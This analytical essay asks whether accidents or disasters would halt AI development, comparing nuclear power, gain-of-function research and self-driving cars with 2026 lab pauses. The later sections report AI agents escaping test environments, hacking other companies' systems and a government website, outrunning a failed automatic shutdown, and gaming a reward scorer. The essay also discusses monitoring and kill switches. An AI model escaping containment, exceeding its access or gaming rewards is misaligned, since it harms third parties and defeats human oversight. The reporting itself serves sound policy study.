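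The argument is therefore strongest for a pandemic somewhat worse than COVID-19, which would overwhelm officials but leave essential workers able to keep working. In a far deadlier pandemic, both governments and AI companies would struggle to operate.

### A financial crash

AI development increasingly depends on borrowed money. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, and was concerned that AI financing was becoming harder to follow and more circular. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so trouble at one quickly reaches the other.

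Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They used to pay for most of their data centres out of their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would, in the third quarter, overtake the cash from their operations. If lenders withdrew, the companies would have to cut construction, but they would still have large businesses in advertising, software and online retail.

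Specialist AI developers are more exposed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and chips and computing time make up more than half of costs at the leading companies with available figures. Recent fundraising gives these developers some protection. In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the host put the rent for a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, and estimated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest funding rounds would each cover the company's computing for the year. But investors often pay in instalments and may be able to withhold later ones if a company falters.

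*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would be the best opportunity to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and distracted, and the public would be angry about the waste. It predicted that the bubble would burst by 2027. Several people replied that a crash would damage AI development less than the essay suggests. The most detailed reply points out that a data centre's owner has already paid for the building and the chips, so if demand falls, the owner still earns more by renting them out cheaply than by switching them off. The surviving developers would get cheap computing for at least the three years or so that the chips last, and researchers under less pressure to release products might use it to try new designs.

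Cheap chips would not help a developer that could no longer pay its researchers. Companies can also easily cut training and research at short notice, because customers keep paying for the existing models, at least for a while. One commenter describes a possible vicious circle in which slower progress discourages investors, so companies cut costs and progress slows further. A deep crash could therefore interrupt frontier training more thoroughly than a grid failure, even if no data centres shut down.

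How long investors would stay away is hard to predict. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak, but internet use kept growing, and Google and Amazon came out of the crash much stronger. Investors could return to AI much sooner if the models were already useful enough to earn money.

A war over Taiwan would probably also cause a financial crash. Chips might not become cheap in that crash, since nobody could make more of them. Developers without cash would have to sell or give up their computing capacity, and the most likely buyers would be governments and the largest cloud companies.

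## What accidents did to nuclear power and virus research

If the chips, power and money survive a disaster, people still have to decide whether to stop developing AI. Nuclear power provides some of the best evidence on how they decide, because it had three famous accidents and researchers can count the reactors that countries built afterwards. Virus research is also useful evidence, because the US government stopped funding some of it after laboratory mishaps in 2014, and many people blame a laboratory for the pandemic that began a few years later.

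### Reactor building before and after the accidents

In March 1979 a stuck valve and a confusing control room led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has conclusively traced a death to it. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The authorities eventually relocated about 315,000 people. In March 2011 a tsunami destroyed the emergency generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

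Judging by the raw numbers, Chernobyl seems to have nearly ended the nuclear industry's growth. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before the accident, and that five years after it the average was four. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors worldwide in 1989 and only 443 in 2019.

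But the industry was in trouble before any of these accidents. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly, and inflation and high interest rates raised the cost of plants that took years to build. In the second half of 1974, American utilities deferred about half of their nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. That year the US Atomic Energy Commission still expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have covered the electricity Americans used in 2016, according to Scientific American.

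The last American reactor construction start before 2013 was in 1977, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. That was two years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused the stop in new construction. It could still have prevented a recovery, and it hurt the plants that utilities had already ordered or half built. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the commercial capacity ordered. Power Magazine attributes this both to weak demand, financing problems and competition from coal, all of which predated the accident, and to the public opposition that followed it.

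### Why the studies disagree

The most dramatic figures in the AI debate come from *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide and reports that countries were more than 90% less likely to build a plant after Chernobyl than before it. But *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island.

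Csereklyei's data cover the capacity of the reactors that 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Csereklyei predicts each country's new construction from what it started the year before and how much energy it used, then checks whether construction fell short of the prediction after an accident. Because an accident's effect might last two years in one country and twenty in another, Csereklyei tried every combination of durations for Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a smaller Swiss accident in 1969, a total of 30,504 regressions per country, and kept the combination that fitted best.

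When Csereklyei pooled the countries, the coefficient for Three Mile Island was −0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Chernobyl it was −0.82 and highly significant. Csereklyei interprets this as 82% more new capacity a year if Chernobyl had not happened. If the logarithms are natural, though, −0.82 means a fall of about 56%, because e^−0.82 ≈ 0.44. Even that figure is rough, and less reliable than the direction of the effect. In at least half of the entries a country started no new capacity, so Csereklyei had to add one megawatt to every entry to take logarithms.

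The effect of Chernobyl also wore off in some places. It ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, but lasted until the end of the data in Germany, Belgium, Canada and several other countries. Distance from Chernobyl did not explain the differences. Csereklyei acknowledges that some of the results are hard to believe. French construction fell after 1986, for example, but France already had more nuclear capacity than it could always use. The United States was the clearest case of a lasting effect from Three Mile Island, although the data leave out the plants that utilities abandoned during construction.

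CNAS does not name the analysis behind its figures. One plausible source is Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), a study of 129 countries from 1965 to 2000, which found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of reactor construction. That probability does not reflect how much a country builds. If France had cut its construction starts from five reactors a year to one, it would still have counted as a country that was building, while the capacity in Csereklyei's data would have fallen sharply. Most of the 129 countries have never built a reactor, so Fuhrmann's results also depend much more than Csereklyei's on countries that were considering their first.

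A statistical indicator for "the years after 1979" also captures everything else that changed then, including a second oil crisis and the slump that had begun in the mid-1970s. Csereklyei allowed the response to start and end at different times in different countries, and in several of them construction rose after Three Mile Island. In the pooled result, these increases offset the collapse in American construction.

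Fuhrmann found the largest effects in democracies and in countries without nuclear power. But in *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied when 79 countries connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid between 1950 and 2018, and found that accidents played only a minor role. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing electricity demand and the means to build a plant, alone or with foreign help. Their study provides little evidence about countries that already had reactors, where Chernobyl could have had its main effect.

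The studies support a large effect from Chernobyl in many countries and from Three Mile Island in one. The 72% figure is a poor basis for predicting that a modest accident in one country would stop a technology everywhere.

### Delays, donations and rival fuels

Few governments banned nuclear power after Chernobyl, so something else must explain why construction slowed. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied changes in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. After Chernobyl, annual growth fell by about 0.7 reactors per country in democracies and hardly changed elsewhere. When they controlled for each country's income, growth fell in both groups, but about four times as much in democracies.

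They argue that democracies give opponents more chances to delay projects. Citizens can protest after a regulator has approved a plant, and the regulator can change the safety requirements during construction. Each change adds to the cost, and investors who have already spent billions may give up. Worldwide, companies have stopped work on 90 reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

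Fossil fuel companies had an interest in these delays. Makarin and colleagues matched the companies' campaign donations to more than 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, particularly when the vote was close. After the accident, the donations increased, and newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more articles critical of nuclear power.

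In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more speeches against nuclear energy after the Chernobyl accident. They did not speak more about other questions of public safety, which makes it less likely that they were simply more worried about accidents than their colleagues. Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners, so the unions had been looking for arguments against it before the accident, and Chernobyl provided one that the public already believed.

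The evidence that lobbying took place is stronger than the evidence that it stopped construction. Reactors take many years to build, so the number that opened after 1986 depended heavily on decisions made in the 1970s. No American utility had started a new reactor since 1977. The number of American reactors would have levelled off around 1990 even without the Chernobyl accident, though the accident and the lobbying may have kept utilities from starting new ones later.

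### Fukushima and the present revival

Csereklyei's and Fuhrmann's data end before Fukushima, so the evidence on that accident comes mainly from what governments did. Germany had extended the lives of its reactors shortly before the accident, but reversed course within months and closed the last three in 2023. Japan took its reactors offline for safety reviews and had no nuclear power for almost two years from September 2013. China kept building reactors. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power* attributes the end of a small nuclear revival in the United States to the accident combined with the discovery of cheap gas.

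Forecasts at the time had mixed success. In the month after the accident, *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann 2011) suggested that it might be premature to expect a large worldwide drop in reactor construction. The 2012 study was more pessimistic and described a true nuclear renaissance as unlikely.

By 2026, nuclear power was seeing something of a revival. *More countries are turning to nuclear power 40 years after the Chernobyl disaster* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026) reports that about 70 reactors are under construction, nearly 40 of them in China. Russia is building 20 abroad. Japan has restarted 15 reactors, Belgium has repealed the law requiring its plants to close, and the US government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. War in the Middle East has made imported oil and gas look less dependable, and the head of the European Commission now calls Europe's retreat from nuclear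 power a "strategic mistake".

Germany is an exception, largely because its plants are being demolished. Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the closures but considers them irreversible, because the plants' operators say they are "too far along with demolition". Japan kept its reactors, so it could restart them when the politics changed.

The accidents had little effect on military nuclear work, which governments could continue even if they gave up nuclear power. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and fell afterwards mainly because the Cold War ended. The United States kept testing weapons underground until 1992. In 1987 it did close a plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, partly because the reactor used graphite, as Chernobyl's did, but by then the country had more plutonium than it needed.

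### The pauses in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic and how to prepare vaccines. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended this kind of work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

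The US government intervened after three mishaps in the summer of 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House suspended federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials soon exempted about half of them, some because they were useful for public health.

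The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended the pause in December 2017. A panel of federal officials would review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. The panel met in private and reviewed only a few projects in its first years, partly because NIH staff decided which projects to send to the panel.

COVID-19 made research on dangerous viruses a national controversy but did not quickly lead to a ban. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the first known outbreak occurred, but nobody has established where the virus came from. In December 2022 Congress stopped the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in China and other "countries of concern", and in 2023 Florida banned the most dangerous experiments. The Biden administration published stricter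 review rules in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

In 2026, federal policy is based on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, the day before the Biden rules were due to start. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy. Institutions that violate the order can lose federal research money for up to five years. NIH identified more than 40 projects that might be covered, including some on tuberculosis. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the White House missed the September 2025 deadline.

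These measures mostly control federal money. Foreign governments can still fund the same experiments, and the order only called for a strategy on privately funded work. Still, the United States has now halted funding for this research twice, first in 2014, a few months after laboratory mishaps that harmed nobody, and again five years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions. Laboratories were clearly at fault for the 2014 mishaps, but the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

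### Soares, lc and their critics

Nate Soares of MIRI used the response to COVID-19 as a test of how governments would respond to an AI disaster. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to do all they could to improve policy on biological risks, as practice for the harder problem of AI. Gain-of-function research should have been easy to restrict. Governments pay for much of it, few scientists depend on it, and a pandemic had just shown what a new virus could do. AI has far more funding, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract. By 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban on gain-of-function research, and the US government was still funding it. Soares concluded that anyone who expects a sensible response to an AI disaster must explain why governments would be so much more likely to follow good advice then.

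Several people replied that Soares was concluding too much from one failure. Governments did act on the millennium bug, on poorly guarded Soviet nuclear material and on asteroids, in some cases before any disaster. One person with policy experience said campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform. Another had found it fairly easy to influence British pandemic policy. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would fall short even if it performed as well as it ever had.

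The American order of 2025 weakens the claim that governments did nothing, and it fits the campaigners' timetable. But it is far from the international ban Soares had in mind.

The pseudonymous forum author lc makes the opposite prediction in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, replying to people who used COVID-19 as Soares does. lc thinks a pandemic is the wrong comparison because it seems natural and leaves nobody obvious to punish, whereas Three Mile Island had a company to blame. Activists had warned of a meltdown and experts had dismissed them. When one happened, the activists won regulation so strict that new plants no longer made economic sense. If people could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, lc expects something close to a shutdown of AI research, along with many misdirected measures like those that followed the September 2001 attacks.

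Support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60% of Americans to about 45% within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. By chance, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, which added to the alarm. But financial problems had already started the collapse in construction that lc's account attributes to the activists and the accident.

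One reply to lc points out that military nuclear work largely escaped the backlash. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while the laboratories carry on. Another reply notes that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by acting alone, but halting its own AI development would not protect it from an AI built elsewhere. Investigators might also argue for a year about whether AI was responsible, and by then the disaster would no longer be news. Other commenters expect a large disaster to produce strong regulation but think small ones, which are more likely, would not.

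lc concedes much of this. The prediction applies only if people clearly blame a company, and lc doubts that a disaster of this kind will happen, because an AI capable of killing millions would probably be capable of killing everyone. Soares and lc are therefore closer than they appear. Both think the public would respond badly to a disaster with an uncertain cause, and neither expects governments to handle the underlying technical problem well.

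CNAS argues from the history of nuclear power that AI disasters should be prevented to protect the AI industry. In the full version of its commentary, published in Just Security, it warns that a backlash could let China overtake the United States, and it recommends a central system for reporting AI incidents. A campaigner for a halt could accept the same forecast and welcome the backlash.

### What makes a halt last

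The airship is the most extreme comparison. "It was a dead technology from that point on," the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said of the Hindenburg disaster, as quoted in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Wooldridge sees a real risk of a similar moment for AI. The German airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. The fire ended passenger airship travel, which was about to lose its customers to aeroplanes anyway, but military use continued. Airships had been struggling for years. Britain had abandoned its programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the US Navy had lost three large airships by 1935. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939, in less than half the time. The Navy went on using small, helium-filled airships to hunt submarines during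 the Second World War.

Substitutes also help explain the nuclear record. Americans could burn coal, and later cheap gas, instead of building new reactors. Japan and South Korea, which import most of their fuel, kept building reactors at a substantial rate when others had stopped. AI Impacts' *nuclear power* estimates that some countries still accept losses of up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year to avoid nuclear power, but voters seldom connect those losses with the decision.

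No other technology does the same work as frontier AI, but existing models are a partial substitute and could keep running during a halt. A hospital or software company would therefore lose nothing on the first day. Pressure to end the halt would grow if people believed that another country was still improving its models, or if the disaster created a need that existing models could not meet.

Military value is a bigger obstacle to a lasting halt in AI than it was in nuclear power or virus research. A government can close its nuclear power stations and keep its warheads, because the two are separate products. The same AI model can write software for a bank and help to plan an air strike, and Tangermann cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude to select targets in Iran. A halt would have to include the armed forces, or development would continue for them alone. Gain-of-function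 research was easier to stop because few governments openly want it for military purposes, although the Soviet Union once ran a large biological weapons programme in secret.

Whether a halt happens and lasts also depends on who would lose from it and how well they could resist. Gain-of-function researchers are few and depend on government grants, yet they and their supporters got the 2014 pause lifted after three years. Nuclear companies were larger, but coal and gas producers stood to gain from their failure and had political influence. AI developers have no comparable rival. Artists, some workers and people who live near data centres might welcome a halt, but they lack the money and access to legislators that the coal industry had.

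A government can also compensate the companies hurt by a shutdown. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the nuclear phase-out. Buying out the AI industry would cost far more, since Anthropic alone spent roughly three times that amount on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

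## What companies and governments did after AI accidents

AI accidents have all been far too small to count as catastrophes, but companies stopped some of their work after several of them, and there are records of what they stopped, who decided and when the work began again. Self-driving cars have the longest record. In 2026 the leading AI laboratories also began to pause parts of their training after their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

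### Self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel was watching a television programme on a phone, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that came with the car.

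In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended road tests in all its test cities the next day. A week later Arizona's governor, who had earlier invited the company to test in the state, withdrew its permission. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and laid off about 300 people. In December, with Pennsylvania's approval, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Its cars had not driven themselves on public roads for nine months, but its engineers had kept working on the software. Uber sold its self-driving division two years later.

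Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also suspended road tests for a time, but Waymo, Google's sister company, did not. Nine days after the crash, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its driverless fleet. That December it opened a paid taxi service in the same metropolitan area where Herzberg died.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, fared worse after an accident that killed nobody. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless rides across the country and never resumed them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December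 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo held similar permits in the same city and kept operating. California let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and by the time General Motors gave up, Waymo provided more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Officials had treated the accident as evidence about Cruise, especially its honesty, rather than about driverless cars in general.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported a week later that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis found that they have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable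 human drivers.

State officials could act quickly against these companies because the companies already needed their permission to drive on public roads. The officials did not need a new law or proof that the whole technology was too dangerous. But a permit covers one company, in one state, for one kind of driving, so withdrawing it left everyone else free to continue. American companies do not need a permit to train an AI model, so a laboratory that has an accident usually decides for itself whether to stop.

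### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of its own tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

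OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then examined each piece of work and restarted it if they judged it safe. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold with no end date. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to collect the evidence that would justify starting the large one.

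OpenAI paused because of the break-in and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It launched Astra within a month of describing the pause.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and the company will not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. After the most serious kind of alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI asked outside groups to study the July incident but decided itself when to restart.

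Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause. The company stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built software to block escape attempts. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, and some was awaiting staff review. Earlier that month, when OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, a contrast Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The statement was about the growing abilities of Anthropic's models, so it did not strictly contradict the pause, but anyone relying on it would have had the wrong impression of what the company was doing.

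Anthropic also stops work when there has been no accident. In February it discarded three days of training because a model began gaming the system that scored its answers. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. Because pauses of a few weeks are partly ordinary quality control, the summer's pauses are weaker evidence that an accident changed the company's course.

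OpenAI paused work on its models again in September, this time more broadly. On the 20th, a research model got around the limits on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It abandoned the research model's training run and planned to start a new one.

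This second pause lasted eleven days, until 1 October, and applied only to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The internet restriction is a lasting change, which Campbell (2026) links to the whole series of incidents in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

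### How much a six-week delay slows AI

No incident prompted the longest pause of the year, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns by predicting text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

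Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and for a time it restricted its own employees' use of one model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the release pause and the pretraining delay as one measure, but only the pretraining delay postpones the building of a better model, while the release pause keeps a finished one from customers. Amodei said the pretraining delay could last beyond January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress.

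The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic postpones one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. It comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which produces a wide range of possible timelines because the inputs are so uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

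On this estimate, the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only about 5 to 7% of that time, because Anthropic's researchers can still test new algorithms, improve existing models and prepare the data during the delay. The next run should therefore start with better methods than it would have had in November.

In the same model, a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help develop the next one, has much larger effects. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of 14 days. If that continued as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The effects are larger because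 the wait applies to each new AI model and interrupts the process in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

These forecasts depend on assumptions about automated research that nobody has been able to test, and Lifland's group wants a much longer halt than Anthropic does. There is little reason to trust the exact number of days, but a delay to one stage of training seems to set back overall progress by much less than the length of the delay.

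Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose a valuable part of its lead while its competitors keep working and the technology arrives at almost the same time. Someone replying to StanislavKrym adds that Anthropic is giving up more than the six weeks, since it is also moving many researchers from improving models to making them safer. That could slow its progress for longer than the pause does.

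### The July letter and the September call

Many people inside the companies wanted a slowdown that applied to all the companies. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

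Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed it within hours but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI was already restricting its own research at the time because of the break-ins.

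In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, supported it. The essay proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic has since admitted evaluators from three organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also hoped the industry would slow down, while OpenAI was describing how AI sped up its research.

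In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. Besides imposing the waiting period, the government could block a dangerous model's release, or its training and use inside the company. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Lifland supports most of the outline but thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries.

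Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stop. An agreement could solve this, but rivals who agree to hold back their products risk scrutiny under American competition law, because cartels do the same to raise prices. According to TechSpot, the September call has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. This legal risk is one reason the companies keep asking for government involvement, and why Anthropic specifies that any joint mechanism should be "lawful".

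*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described both the need for coordination and the legal problem with it. In its proposed scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, the least demanding part of the scheme. But each company then chose what to pause and resumed by its own standard.

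### Marketing and regulatory capture

In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) doubted OpenAI's motives. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At about the same time, OpenAI ran so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause in training could benefit OpenAI by freeing chips for paying customers. But the shortage came from demand for Astra, which OpenAI released after the August pause, so the shortage cannot explain that pause.

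Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes them as competing to seem the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His complaint holds even if the companies were sincere, because customers and governments learned the details of the August pauses from the companies themselves, mostly after the training had resumed, and had no way to check them.

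David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. The criticism is stronger against the plan's audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionately more. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, because the leading companies are the most likely to have those. Sacks's response also suggests that the companies could have trouble getting even the rules they ask for from the present administration.

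### Washington, Brussels and Canberra

The companies decided on the pauses themselves, while the US government investigated and encouraged cooperation. Senators opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It also published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to admitting independent evaluators. Representative Ted Lieu's office used concern about Astra to promote the kill-switch bill. Congress may do more in 2027. CyberScoop describes the November midterm elections as partly a backlash against AI and data centres, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has said that regulating AI will be a top priority.

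The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. An investigation could settle whether the exemption still applies once an agent has left the test and broken into somebody else's computer. Any investigation would open more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins.

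Australia learned even later of an incident on its own systems. In June an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was preparing tighter rules on AI, according to Information Age. Australia can regulate what companies sell there and require faster reports, but it has no authority over training in the United States.

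OpenAI says it will promote international methods for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Until governments agree on one, a country harmed by a foreign model has to rely on the developer to report the incident, and on the developer or its home government to stop the work.

### When the accident is much larger

In July, the laboratories could act within hours because the accidents happened in their own or their partners' tests. They had records of what the agents did, knew which model was responsible and controlled the computers it ran on. Little of this would be true of an attack that used a downloaded model.

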